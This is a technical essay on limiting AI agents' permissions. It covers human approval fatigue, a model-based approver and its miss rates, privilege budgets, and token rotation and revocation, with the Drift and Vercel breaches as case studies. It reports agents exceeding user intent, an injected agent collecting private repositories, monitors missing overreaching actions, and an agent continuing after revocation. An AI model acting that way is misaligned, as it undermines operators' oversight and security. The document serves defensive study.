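People who approve many requests may stop reading them, which is known as approval fatigue. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor's figure that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. The figure comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a March 2026 engineering post by John Hughes, which doesn't give the number of users, the period or the method. In August, Anthropic put the rate at 97%, again without describing the sample.

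Most prompts from a coding agent concern routine commands that users are right to approve, so a high approval rate doesn't show that they judge prompts poorly. At a 93% approval rate, users would refuse about 70 of every 1,000 prompts. If five of the 1,000 were dangerous, those 70 refusals could include all five or none.

Anthropic's August study tested how well people review permission prompts. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and told them only that it was a coding study. It replaced one permission prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

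The testers worked in an environment made for the study, where mistakes had no consequences for them, so people guarding their own systems would probably catch more. The decline over a session is suggestive, but the testers who reached 50 prompts may be the ones who click quickly. Anthropic also published the study to justify replacing human approval with its own product. Even so, 13.6% is low enough that an operator shouldn't treat a click on "approve" as proof that someone examined the request.

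Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may have rejected many plans for reasons unrelated to security, but the gap suggests that people engage more with one substantial decision than with a stream of small ones. Operators can use this by choosing scopes that make step-up requests rare. An approver who gets ten blocked tickets a day will soon click through them, but would have time to read one a month.

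### Letting another model approve

A second model can answer immediately and doesn't get tired. Anthropic built one for Claude Code that reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, then allows or blocks each action. It isn't given the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision, or the results of tool calls, which might contain injected instructions. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the system escalates to a person, or stops the agent if nobody is available.

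In March, this model wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. It also let through 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. Because there were only 52 cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent. For example, a request to tidy up a proposed code change doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

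*Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (Tu and Tu, 2026) cites worse results from an outside stress test, in which the model missed up to 81% of excessive actions and 36.8% of actions never reached the model. Anthropic's August study reported that a later version blocked 89% of the planted commands that the human testers faced.

One incident inside Anthropic closely resembles a step-up request. A user asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, but Claude chose a cloud role with full administrative control. The approving model blocked the action because the role didn't match the request. An approving model for the support agent would have to treat the operator's instructions as the user's wishes and ignore anything in a customer's ticket that looks like consent.

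### Showing the agent what authority costs

Approval comes after the agent has chosen a tool. Parkinson and colleagues propose "elastic least privilege", in which the agent's planner, the part that chooses its actions, sees how much authority each option would use before it chooses. The agent normally holds a small baseline of permissions. It can borrow others from a wider set, called the envelope, which its owner has fixed in advance. Borrowing draws on a budget that refills over time. A further limit, the ceiling, lists combinations of permissions that the agent may never hold. Borrowed permissions expire automatically, and the agent can return them early to save budget.

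The price of borrowed permissions per minute is

cost = s × Σ h · w

Here w is the weight of each borrowed permission, such as 3 for writing. The factor h starts at 1 and rises with each recent request, including refused ones. The multiplier s rises as the session gets closer to a forbidden combination. For the combination of untrusted input, sensitive data, and a way to send information out or change something, s is 1.5 when the session has one of the three and 3 when it has two. The system refuses any request that would complete the combination.

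The support agent already reads customers' messages and sends mail, so it has two of the three. Borrowing files.write would use 3 × 3 = 9 units a minute, or 180 for a 20-minute loan. Borrowing files.read would add the third by exposing the agent to customers' contracts, so the system would refuse however many units the agent offered. It would still refuse if the agent had returned an earlier permission, because information the agent has read stays in its working memory.

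In Parkinson and colleagues' example, a coding agent must repair a failing build. Requesting read and write access for 20 minutes at the start would use 240 units of its budget. The agent instead reads for six minutes to find the fault, adds write access for six minutes, and then returns both, using 93 units in total. In a second example, an injected instruction makes the agent collect private code. It obtains eight private repositories before the budget runs out, and the ceiling blocks both of its attempts to publish. The owner receives one request covering 22 further repositories, which is much easier to recognise as an attack than 22 separate prompts.

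These figures come from a short simulation with settings chosen to illustrate the idea. Nobody has yet shown that a planner would respond to the prices, and Parkinson and colleagues present this as the main open question. The limits hold whether or not the planner responds to the prices, but only if every route to the agent's tools passes through the system that issues credentials. The budget limits how much access the agent holds and for how long, but not the harm it can do in that time. An agent can leak a file in seconds, so access whose misuse can't be undone must either require approval for each use or be placed above the ceiling. A hijacked agent could also waste the budget and block legitimate work.

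### Training agents to use less authority

Training could reduce the number of step-up requests by making agents less inclined to reach for powerful tools. Tu and Tu trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-4B, on 1,500 synthetic tasks involving a command line and MCP tools. Their system scored every action from 0 to 1 on six kinds of authority:

- changing data,
- running code,
- reaching outside the environment,
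- reading secrets,
- affecting more than the task's target,
- leaving lasting changes.

It then subtracted the level the task required and penalised any excess. The model earned most of its reward for completing the task, so it couldn't score well by refusing to act.

The main measure, safe success, required the model to complete the task with supporting evidence and without excess authority. On 500 tasks kept out of training, safe success rose 34 percentage points, from 64.36% to 98.48%. Most of the gain came from completing more tasks, as the reported counts imply that the overall completion rate rose about 30 points, from 68.9% to 99.3%. The share of completed tasks with excess authority, a better measure of restraint, fell from 6.6% to 0.8%.

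The headline result also comes from the best of three training runs. On a smaller set of 206 tasks, that run scored 97.6% and the other two about 86%, up from 61.7% before training. A typical run might therefore gain about 25 points.

The restraint didn't carry over well to unfamiliar situations. The trained model chose a tool with more privilege than it needed in 45.0% of the 544 scenarios that Yang and colleagues built to study this problem, compared with 45.2% before training. Training on another 400 tasks, half of them modelled on those scenarios, reduced the rate to 38.1%. Adding an instruction to prefer low privilege reduced it further to 26.7%.

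Tu and Tu state that training cannot guarantee enforcement, and they recommend keeping permission gates and sandboxes. A trained agent may ask for files.write less often, but only the file store or a checkpoint in front of it can prevent the agent from using that permission.

### Working rules for the support agent

The operator can write these ideas into a short policy before the first request to restore access arrives. The support agent keeps its three scopes permanently and may regain files.write for a single task. It may never regain mail.read or files.read, and an approver handling a request cannot override that limit. Changing the limit requires the same review as the original choice of scopes.

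| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| The agent requests files.write for a ticket that staff have marked as a contract dispute | A supervisor may approve one save in that customer's folder, within 20 minutes |
| Nobody answers within 30 minutes | A colleague handles the ticket |
| The agent requests files.write three times in one day | The gateway refuses further requests until someone has read the tickets |
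| The agent requests mail.read or files.read | The gateway refuses and records the ticket |
| A tool appears or its description changes | The gateway hides the tool until someone has reviewed it |

The one-save limit matters as much as the expiry time, because at 10 calls a second the agent could make 12,000 calls in 20 minutes, while the task needs only one. A separate short-lived token for the task also avoids adding files.write to the standing grant, where someone would have to remember to remove it.

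Several repeat requests for removed access within an hour suggest a fault or an injected instruction, while a steady flow over weeks suggests that the original cut was wrong. If contract disputes arrive at random once in 90 days on average, the chance of three or more in a 30-day month is about 0.5%, so three would be a good reason to revisit the estimate. Parkinson and colleagues suggest that frequent borrowing should prompt a review of the baseline access but not decide the outcome. The agent may need files.write every week and still be too exposed to hostile messages to hold it permanently.

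The agent's tools also change after the operator has chosen its scopes, which is called tool-set drift. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026, a growing share of which take actions. If the ticket system's vendor adds a tool for merging customer accounts and places it under tickets.write, the support agent can use it immediately without a step-up request, because it already holds that scope. Changing a tool's description can have a similar effect, because the model relies on descriptions to decide which tool to use and when.

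To catch such changes, the operator can store a copy of each tool's name, description, inputs and required scopes, and have the gateway compare it with the current version whenever the agent loads its tools. Zhou and Zhang describe ETDI, a scheme in which providers sign and number each version of a tool's definition. A valid signature confirms who published the new version, but the operator still has to decide whether the support agent should have a tool that merges customer accounts.

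## What rotation and revocation stop when an agent is compromised

Suppose the ticket system's log shows calls made with the support agent's token from an address that nobody at the company recognises. The operator can rotate the agent's credentials, which replaces them and invalidates the old ones, or revoke them, which leaves the agent without access. Either step stops anyone from using a copied token, though not always at once. Rotation does not help if a hostile ticket is steering the agent or the agent has misread its instructions, because the same process receives the new token with the same scopes.

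The table also covers two precautions an operator has to set up in advance: short-lived access tokens, and tokens bound to a key, which work only for a client that can prove it holds that key.

| What has gone wrong | Rotation | Revocation | Short lifetime | Tokens bound to a key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied access token | Stops the copy once resource servers refuse the old token | Stops the copy once resource servers refuse it | Stops the copy at expiry | Stops the copy unless the thief also has the key |
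| Copied refresh token | Stops the copy, or exposes it when both holders refresh | Stops new access tokens; issued ones may work until expiry | Doesn't stop the copy, but can expose it sooner | Stops the copy unless the thief also has the key |
| Stolen client key | Stops the thief from getting new tokens; issued ones may still work | Fails alone, because the thief can get new tokens | Fails, because the thief can get new tokens | Usually fails, because the thief can get tokens bound to a key they hold |
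| Hijacked agent | Fails, because the hijacked process gets the new token | Stops further calls, including legitimate ones | Only shortens the delay after revocation | Fails, because the process can use the key |
| Agent exceeding its instructions | Fails, because the agent keeps the same scopes | Stops further calls, including legitimate ones | Only shortens the delay after revocation | Fails, because the agent is the rightful user of the key |

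The operator often doesn't know at first which row applies. Calls from an unfamiliar address suggest a copied credential. Strange calls from the agent's usual address suggest a hijacked or mistaken agent, although an intruder on the agent's machine would leave the same trace. Until the operator can tell from the logs, revoking access and stopping the agent is safer than rotating its credentials and letting it continue.

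### When the agent itself is the problem

If the operator shortened the token's lifetime to five minutes, a hijacked support agent would receive a new token every five minutes. Binding the token to a key doesn't help either, because the agent's process holds the key or can get signatures from the component that does.

Revocation stops a hijacked agent only while the agent stays disconnected. If the head of support approves it again while the hostile ticket is still in the queue, the agent may read the same instructions and resume the attack with a new token. Some agents store notes between tasks, and an injected instruction can remain in those notes. The operator should stop the process, revoke its access, and remove the hostile text and any stored notes that came from it before reconnecting the agent. People have to answer the tickets until the agent is reconnected.

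Rotation and revocation have the same four results when an agent exceeds its instructions with no attacker involved, but recovery is simpler because nobody is trying to keep the access. The operator can stop the process, correct the instructions and restart the agent, often with the same credentials.

### Revoking a token

RFC 7009, a 2013 standard by Lodderstedt and colleagues, defines how a client requests token revocation. The client sends the token and its own credentials to the authorization server over an encrypted connection. The server checks the client's identity, confirms that it issued the token to that client, and invalidates the token. If the server replies that it is temporarily unavailable, the client must assume the token still exists and may try again later.

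Servers that follow the standard must support revoking refresh tokens. The standard only recommends support for revoking access tokens, and a server without it returns an error. A server that revokes an access token may also leave the refresh token valid, so a thief with a usable copy of the refresh token could immediately get another access token. An operator who has to act quickly should revoke the refresh token, which stops new access tokens and, on many servers, invalidates existing ones too.

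Products differ in what a single revocation request ends. According to *Revoke Token*, the documentation for the email service Resend, revoking a refresh token ends the whole grant, and a client can't revoke an access token separately. Under Authlete's *Token revocation policy*, revoking either an access token or its refresh token also invalidates the other. With both products, a resource server that checks tokens locally may still accept a revoked access token until it expires, so the operator has to confirm that the revocation took effect.

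A revocation request has to contain the token, so an operator can't revoke a token they have never seen. If a thief has already used a copied refresh token to get a replacement, the operator won't have that replacement to submit. The operator can avoid this problem by withdrawing the whole grant from the provider's administration page. Lodderstedt and colleagues designed the revocation request procedure mainly to clear away unneeded tokens, and they state that it isn't meant as a general defence against theft.

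If an agent's client key, the secret it uses to prove its identity, is stolen, the operator needs to both rotate the key and revoke the agent's tokens. If the support agent acted in its own right, a thief with its key could authenticate and get a new token seconds after the operator revoked the old one. Replacing the key stops this, but tokens issued under the old key may keep working. The operator should replace the key before revoking the tokens, because otherwise the thief could get another token between the two steps. Some providers accept two keys at once to make planned changes easier, so in an emergency the operator also has to delete the old key.

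With a delegated permission, a thief needs the agent's refresh token as well as the key. Software often stores both in the same place, so a thief who finds one may well find the other.

### How refresh-token rotation exposes a thief

The IETF's *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (RFC 9700) describes how servers that rotate refresh tokens at every refresh can detect a theft when someone reuses an old token. The server records which token replaced which, so it can recognise a used token.

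Suppose the support agent receives an access token and a refresh token at 10:00, and a thief copies the refresh token along with anything else needed to use it.

1. At 10:05 the thief refreshes. The server issues an access token and a replacement refresh token, and invalidates the original.
2. At 11:00 the agent's access token expires, so its software sends the original refresh token.
3. The server recognises a token that it has already replaced. It can't tell which of the two parties is the thief, so it revokes the active refresh token, which in this case the thief holds.
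4. Neither party can refresh any more. The head of support has to approve the agent again.

If the agent refreshes before the thief does, the thief's attempt triggers the same response. The agent loses its access too, but the thief never gets a new token.

The thief in the example could refresh again at 10:59 and get an access token that resource servers accept until 11:59 if they check tokens locally. That gives the thief 114 minutes from 10:05, or 68,400 calls at 10 a second. With five-minute access tokens, the agent would refresh within five minutes of the theft, and the thief's last access token would expire no more than five minutes later, limiting the thief to under 6,000 calls. Shorter lifetimes help against a copied refresh token only because the agent refreshes more often, which exposes the copy sooner.

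The theft can also go unnoticed indefinitely, because the server detects it only if both the agent and the thief try to refresh. Suppose the company had switched the agent off the night before without withdrawing its grant. Nobody would send the original refresh token again, and the thief could keep refreshing while appearing to be an ordinary client. The IETF recommends that refresh tokens expire after a period without use, but the thief's refreshes would count as use. To prevent this, the operator can withdraw the grant when retiring an agent, or choose a provider that puts a fixed end date on every grant.

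Reuse detection also misses a thief who copies only an access token, because that thief never refreshes it. It doesn't catch a hijacked agent either, because the agent still uses each refresh token once and in the right order. It can raise false alarms, for example when several copies of the agent share one refresh token, but the operator should still treat an alarm as a theft until the logs show another cause.

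The IETF requires refresh tokens for public clients to be either rotated or bound to a key. Public clients are software that can't store a secret securely, such as an agent installed on users' laptops. The support agent runs on the company's server and proves its identity with a secret, so its provider may not rotate its refresh tokens. The operator needs to check whether it does before relying on reuse detection.

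### Tokens that work only with a key

Ordinary access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds a copy. A key-bound token is linked to a private key that the client keeps and never sends. The authorization server records a fingerprint of the matching public key, usually inside the token, and the resource server refuses the token unless the caller proves it holds the private key. WorkOS recommends key binding specifically to protect against stolen and leaked access tokens.

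There are two standard ways to provide the proof:

- With DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession, RFC 9449), the client signs a short statement for each call. The statement includes the address of the call, the kind of request, the time and a fingerprint of the access token, so a thief can't reuse it for a different call.
- With mutual TLS (RFC 8705), the client proves that it holds the key when it opens the encrypted connection. The resource server then compares the client's certificate with the fingerprint linked to the token.

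If the support agent's access token leaked into a log file, a thief could not use it without the private key. This protection applies from the moment of the theft, whereas revocation can start only after someone notices it. It works only if every resource server checks for proof that the caller holds the key. If the file store accepted the token without that proof, the thief could still use it there.

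The protection also depends on where the key is stored. A thief who copies the agent's entire configuration may get both the token and the key. Keeping the key in hardware that signs requests but never releases the key prevents it from being copied, though an intruder who controls the agent's machine can still use the hardware to sign requests. If DPoP uses a separate key for binding tokens, a thief who has stolen the client key can authenticate as the agent, create a new binding key and request tokens bound to it.

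### How many calls get through after revocation

A revocation takes time to reach the servers that enforce it, and a fast agent can make many calls in that time. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) calculates the maximum number of calls that could succeed under four arrangements after the authorization server revokes access. The simulated agent made 100 calls per tick, an abstract unit of time.

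| Arrangement | Upper bound on later calls | Simulated result | Support agent at 10 calls a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the token to expire | Rate × lifetime | 6,000 | 36,000 with a one-hour token; 3,000 with a five-minute token |
| Check the token's status at intervals | Rate × (delivery delay + interval) | 2,400 | 650 with a five-second delay and a one-minute interval |
| Push the revocation out at once | Rate × delivery delay | 500 | 50 with a five-second delay |
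| Give each credential a fixed call budget, n | n | 50 | 50 with a budget of 50 |

With the one-hour token, the agent can make 36,000 more calls in the worst case, when the operator revokes access just after the agent has refreshed the token. If the operator revokes access at a random moment in the hour, the agent can make 18,000 more calls on average. With the five-minute token, the average is 1,500.

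These figures assume that a thief works at the agent's normal speed. Unless the resource servers limited the rate, a thief who made 100 calls a second could make 360,000 with the one-hour token and 500 before a five-second push arrived. A call budget of 50 would still allow only 50, because each credential is issued for a fixed number of calls. The holder then has to ask the issuing server for another, and the server refuses if it has revoked access. A rate limit slows the holder down but leaves the credential valid. *Agent Control Protocol* (Fernandez, 2026) describes tokens that each authorise a single action, which amounts to a call budget of one.

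Smaller call budgets create more renewal traffic. Parakhin estimates that a budget of 50 adds a renewal for 2% of calls, and a budget of 10 adds one for 10%. At 10 calls a second, the support agent would use up a budget of 50 every five seconds and renew its credential 720 times an hour, compared with 12 times for a five-minute token. While the agent keeps up that rate, a budget of 50 gives about the same protection as a token that lasts five seconds. The budget protects better if calls speed up but worse if they stop, because an idle token could keep its unused calls for months, so a credential with a call budget also needs an expiry time. Parakhin's limit also applies to each scope separately, so three scopes with budgets of 50 would allow 150 calls.

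The simulation adds little to the formulas. In the scenario shown in the table, the agent's rate never changed and the program applied the same rules as the formulas, so all ten runs matched the predictions exactly. The 120-fold advantage of the budget over expiry results from setting the lifetime to 60 ticks and the budget to 50. The figure of 2,400 calls for checking at intervals depends on a delivery delay of one tick, but the scenario's settings list a delay of five, which would give 2,800.

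Parakhin's other two scenarios support call budgets less strongly than the headline result does. In one, ten agents acted more slowly, and the budget allowed an average of 32.3 calls, compared with 29.9 for expiry and 14.9 for a push. The tokens had only 20 ticks left at revocation, which helped expiry. In the other, the budget allowed 184 times fewer calls than expiry, but none of the tokens could expire during the run because they lasted 3,000 ticks and the run lasted only 300.

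Parakhin, a data engineer at Okta, is the study's only author and has published the code. The tests involved at most ten simulated agents and no real authorization server. Parakhin assumes that an agent stops when it learns that its credential is invalid or when its own count reaches zero, but a thief would ignore both. To limit a thief, the resource servers or a gateway must receive the revocation and keep the count, and a resource server that is offline when the revocation is sent could miss it.

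Parakhin acknowledges that a budget limits the number of calls but not the harm they do, since an attacker can choose the 50 most damaging calls. A single call can also retrieve a lot of data, as thieves showed in the summer of 2025.

### The Salesloft Drift thefts

Drift is an AI chatbot that many companies use on their websites. Its owner, Salesloft, held OAuth tokens that connected Drift to customers' other systems, including Salesforce, where companies keep sales records and support cases. According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, an attacker had access to the company's GitHub account between March and June 2025. The attacker then got into Drift's AWS environment and took the customers' tokens.

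Between 8 and 18 August, the attacker used these tokens to export data from customers' Salesforce systems. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) concluded in Google's account of its investigation, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, that the attacker's main aim was to find more credentials. The attacker searched the exported data for passwords, AWS keys and access tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Cyber Jill reported in *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration* that Larsen said more than 700 organisations were potentially affected.

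On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens for Salesforce. This prevented the attacker from using those tokens again, but the exports had begun 12 days earlier, and the last known one had ended two days before the revocation. Because the theft took 12 days to discover, using five-minute access tokens instead of one-hour ones would have made little difference. A one-hour token that outlived the revocation would have lengthened the exposure by about 0.3%.

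The first revocation also missed some of the stolen tokens. On 9 August, an attacker used tokens from a separate product, Drift Email, to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google's investigators confirmed this theft on 28 August, and the company then revoked those tokens, at least 19 days after their first known misuse. Before the confirmation, Salesloft had told customers who didn't connect Drift to Salesforce that the incident did not affect them.

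After revoking the Salesforce tokens, Salesloft asked customers to reconnect Drift. Its 20 August notice mentioned a security issue but, as Krebs on Security (2025) points out, did not indicate that anyone had already stolen tokens. Mandiant, the security firm Salesloft hired to investigate, later dated the intrusion from 22 March to 5 September. Customers who reconnected promptly therefore gave new tokens to a platform that investigators had not finished securing. Salesloft does not report that anyone stole the replacement tokens, but an operator who rotates a hijacked agent's token takes the same risk.

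Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September. It also rotated the client keys it managed centrally, and reports that this invalidated all the affected OAuth tokens. Customers who had connected other systems with their own API keys had to revoke each key with its provider. Drift came back online on 16 September, with some connections still to restore.

Key-bound tokens might have stopped the exports, but only if the attacker could not also take or use the keys from Drift's AWS environment. Salesloft told customers that legitimate Drift traffic came from a published list of addresses, while many of the attacker's calls came through Tor, a network that hides the caller's location. A resource server could have refused those calls with a simpler check, by accepting Drift's tokens only from the listed addresses. The support agent's operator can apply the same restriction wherever the ticket and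 mail systems allow it, though it would not stop an intruder who makes calls from the agent's own server.

The attacker used a bulk export job to copy the text of one customer's support cases, Cloudflare's, in just over three minutes, according to Salesforce Ben, a news site about Salesforce. A newly issued five-minute token would have lasted long enough for that export. The Record reports that Salesforce and Salesloft notified Cloudflare on 23 August, six days after the last export from its system.

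Cloudflare then searched the stolen text and found 104 of its own API tokens. It saw no suspicious activity involving them but rotated them all. Revoking Drift's access could not have invalidated these tokens, because Cloudflare had issued them separately. The support agent's operator has the same problem, since customers may paste passwords and keys into tickets. If a thief has used tickets.read, the operator needs to search the exposed tickets for credentials and tell the owners to replace them.

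### The Vercel breach

In 2026 a similar theft affected Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, through an AI product the company had never bought. The product, which Context.ai released for consumers in June 2025, let AI agents act in a user's other applications. Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026) reports that at least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions, which Vercel's settings appear to have permitted.

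In March 2026, Context.ai discovered an intruder in its AWS environment. It hired the security firm CrowdStrike, notified one customer it had identified as affected, and shut the environment down. It learned only on 19 April, after receiving information from Vercel, that the intruder had probably also stolen some users' OAuth tokens before the shutdown and appeared to have used one to get into Vercel's Google Workspace.

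Shutting down the environment could not invalidate those tokens. They had already been copied elsewhere, and Google, which held the underlying grants, would accept them until they expired or someone revoked them. Similarly, an operator who responds to a compromise by deleting the agent's server leaves any stolen tokens valid.

According to Vercel (2026), the attacker then took over the employee's Google Workspace account and used it to get into the employee's Vercel account. From there the attacker reached internal systems and decrypted customers' environment variables, which are settings that often contain passwords and keys. Variables that customers marked as "sensitive" have extra protection against being read, and Vercel reports theft only of unmarked ones. Vercel initially found a limited group of affected customers and later identified a small number of others.

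Neither company explains how access through a token led to control of the whole account. They also don't say when the attacker first got into Vercel's systems or when anyone revoked the token, so readers can't work out how long the token remained useful after the theft.

By the time the companies understood the theft, revoking the employee's grant would have blocked only the attacker's original way in. The attacker had already moved on to other accounts and read credentials that did not depend on that grant. Vercel told customers to replace any exposed credentials, and to do so before deleting a project or account, because the stolen credentials could still give access to their production systems after the deletion.

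## Confirming that a revocation has taken effect

Suppose the operator revokes the support agent's grant and the administration page shows "access revoked". This message means that the authorization server has updated its own records. The ticket system, the mail system and the file store each check tokens separately, so any of them may still accept the old token. The operator has to find out whether each system still accepts it, and whether anything the agent started earlier is still running.

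### How a revocation reaches other systems

The Shared Signals Framework (SSF) gives authorization servers a standard way to tell other systems about a revocation. It delivers messages called security event tokens, which report revocations and other events (Tulshibagwale, 2025, *SGNL welcomes the publication of the final Shared Signals and CAEP specifications!*). The sender (here the authorization server) and the receiver (such as the mail system) first agree on which events to exchange, about whom, and by what method. They can also check that the connection between them works.

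A companion specification, the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP), defines the events. Cappalli and Tulshibagwale (2025), in *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0*, list eight, of which three matter most for an agent:

- "Session revoked" reports that a session has ended.
- "Token claims change" gives new values for information inside a token already issued. The specification's examples concern a user's role and network, but an issuer could in principle use it to announce that a six-scope token now has three.
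- "Credential change" reports that someone has created, changed, revoked or deleted a credential, such as a password or certificate.

The specification covers "human or robotic users", so an agent can be the subject of an event. A session-revoked event may include the time of the revocation, but this does not show when the receiver began to refuse the agent's calls.

SSF and CAEP became final specifications on 2 September 2025, according to the OpenID Foundation's *Shared Signals Working Group* page. A profile meant to help different vendors' CAEP products work together is still unfinished. The working group decided on 15 September 2026 to revise the text and restart the review in response to reviewers' comments, according to the OpenID Foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026). The support agent's operator therefore has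 to ask the mail system's vendor whether the system accepts these events.

Slow adoption now explains the lack of coordination between systems better than a missing standard does. Some vendors still describe the problem as a missing protocol, as Kolhe (2026) does in *AI Security* when discussing the Drift thefts, in which the affected organisations had no shared way to learn that the tokens were compromised. But SSF had been final for six months when the article appeared, and Kolhe works on AI agent products at Okta, which sells software for such coordination. In the Drift case, faster signals after the revocation would mainly have let customers such as Cloudflare start searching the stolen data for keys sooner.

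### What each acknowledgement confirms

SSF can deliver an event in two ways. The sender can push it to the receiver, using the standard *Push-Based Security Event Token (SET) Delivery Using HTTP* (Backman, Jones and colleagues). Or the receiver can ask for new events at intervals, using *Poll-Based Security Event Token (SET) Delivery Using HTTP* (Jones, Scurtescu and colleagues, 2020).

A receiver that gets a valid pushed event replies with the code 202 ("accepted"). According to an earlier IETF draft of the standard, the sender no longer needs to keep the event once it gets this reply. The receiver should check and store the event before replying, but the reply is not evidence that it has acted on the event. If the receiver later fails to pass the event on, the sender may no longer have a copy to resend.

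*Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes a way to start a revocation from outside the authorization server. A security tool or a company's login system sends a user's identifier, and the authorization server revokes all of that user's tokens and requires a new login before issuing more. Unlike a request under the 2013 revocation standard, this one doesn't have to include the tokens. If the support agent acts with the head of support's authority, revoking tokens by her identifier would also cut off her other applications.

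Parecki's draft requires the server to revoke refresh tokens but only recommends revoking access tokens, because the server may have no way to revoke self-contained ones. The success code, 204, means that revocation has begun, and the server can return it without having revoked any access tokens. The server can choose to send a CAEP event once it has revoked all the user's tokens. Few operators are likely to find the draft implemented in their providers' products, because it has no formal standing in the IETF and expired in August 2026 without a newer version.

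| Message | What it confirms | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 204 reply to a global revocation request | The authorization server has accepted the request and begun | Whether any access token has stopped working |
| 202 reply to a pushed event | The receiver has got a valid event | Whether the receiver has acted on it |
| Acknowledgement of a polled event | The receiver has collected the event | Whether the receiver has acted on it |
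| Optional completion event | The authorization server has revoked all the user's tokens and requires a new login | Whether every gateway now refuses the agent |

### Six stages from record to effect

*Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) divides the path of a revocation into six stages. It describes a system in which a receiver passes incoming revocation events to several gateways, each of which keeps its own record of what the agent may do.

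| Stage | What has happened |
|---|---|
| C0 | The issuer has recorded the revocation |
| C1 | The sender has stored the event in a queue for delivery |
| C2 | The receiver has acknowledged the event |
| C3 | The receiver has verified the event and stored it |
| C4 | Every gateway has begun to refuse the agent and has returned a receipt |
| C5 | No protected operation has gone through any gateway during a set observation period |

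They count a revocation as complete when

Complete(e, W) = C0(e) ∧ C4(g, e) ∧ C5(g, e, W), for every gateway g in G(e)

Here, e is the permission that the issuer revoked, G(e) is the set of gateways that might accept it, and W is the observation period. C1 to C3 don't appear because they only track delivery.

Liu and colleagues prove that evidence ending at C3 can't establish that a revocation succeeded. They compare two cases in which the issuer records the revocation and the receiver acknowledges and stores it. In one case, every gateway then refuses the agent's calls. In the other, the event never reaches one gateway, which carries out a call. The evidence up to C3 is the same in both cases, so a check that uses only this evidence must return the same result for both, whether "complete" or "incomplete", and will be wrong about one of them.

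The proof doesn't apply if the system guarantees more about its gateways. For example, each gateway could refuse every call after a minute without contact from its receiver. The operator could then wait a minute and know that even a disconnected gateway had stopped accepting the agent's calls. However, a network fault would also stop legitimate work.

Receipts from the gateways are better evidence, but they still describe the gateways' settings rather than what happened to the data. C5 requires someone to look at the files, database or mailbox that the agent could change. Even then, the verdict covers only the gateways on the operator's list and the period observed.

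### When half the gateways miss the event

Liu and colleagues tested the gap between C3 and C4 on 16 machines in Amazon's cloud. Eight were gateways. The other eight ran

- Keycloak, an open-source identity server, and its database,
- two receivers, A and B, each responsible for four gateways,
- a file service and a database service for the agent's calls to change,
- a program that made the calls and another that caused the fault.

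In each round, Keycloak ended a session and sent the event to both receivers. The test program then made 225 calls, each of which would create one file or one database row if a gateway let it through. The researchers counted the results by inspecting the files and rows rather than relying on the gateways' replies.

When everything worked, the gateways refused all 225 calls. The researchers then blocked the connection from receiver B to its four gateways and left every other connection open. Receiver B still acknowledged the revocation with a 202 and stored it, but its gateways let through all 112 of the agent's calls assigned to them, which created 56 files and 56 rows. Once the researchers removed the block, the gateways received the revocation event and refused every call.

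The test layout fixed the failure rate of 49.78% (112 of 225) in advance, so this rate is not an estimate of how often revocations fail in real systems. If the fault had cut off one of receiver B's gateways instead of four, it would have let through about 28 calls, or about 12%. The researchers ran 30 rounds on each of two separate sets of machines and got the same count every time, so the result is repeatable, but the 60 rounds are not 60 independent observations of real deployments.

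A gateway that never receives a revocation will go on accepting calls. Keycloak recorded the event as delivered in both the failed and the successful rounds, so an operator who looked only at the delivery status would have seen no difference.

In a separate test, polling also worked. Before receiver B polled, its gateway allowed calls that receiver A's gateway refused. After receiver B polled and applied the event, both gateways refused all 225 calls. But polling couldn't recover a pushed event that receiver B had acknowledged and then failed to pass on, because Keycloak no longer treated it as pending. A system that retries until the gateways return receipts would avoid this problem.

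Liu and colleagues also simulated ten ways to spread revocations among 1,000 gateways. With direct messages blocked to 20% of them, gateways that only read a shared log every ten seconds let through about 51 calls each on average. A system that added direct messages and let gateways repair one another's records let through fewer than one, using 8 messages per gateway instead of 6. Checking the agent's status on every request took 600 messages per gateway. When the simulation blocked half the gateways, the repair system still let through fewer than two calls each, but it needed 9.5 messages per gateway, more than the limit of 8.1 the researchers had set beforehand.

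### A live agent after its access ends

The 225 calls followed a fixed script, so they did not show how a real agent reacts when a system refuses a call. To test this, Liu and colleagues ran an existing test agent, based on GPT-4.1 mini, on ten tasks involving files and databases. They revoked the agent's access just after its first tool call and let it keep choosing its own actions. They ran each task twice with a working revocation and twice with one that the receivers had stored but not passed to the gateways.

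| | Revocation reached the gateways | Revocation stopped at the receivers |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with later calls | 17 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Later calls | 31 | 344 |
| Calls allowed | 0 | 344 |
| Changes to files or databases | 0 | 145 |

The agent averaged fewer than two further calls per run when the gateways refused it and about 19 when they didn't, so the totals of 31 and 344 don't measure the same sequence of attempts. They do show that ending the session at the identity server didn't by itself stop this agent, which had no reason to stop while its calls still succeeded.

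The agent also performed poorly, passing the benchmark's check in only 4 of the full experiment's 60 runs, some of which involved no revocation. The test is good evidence that a live agent can keep changing data after a failed revocation, but weaker evidence about how much useful or harmful work a current model would finish.

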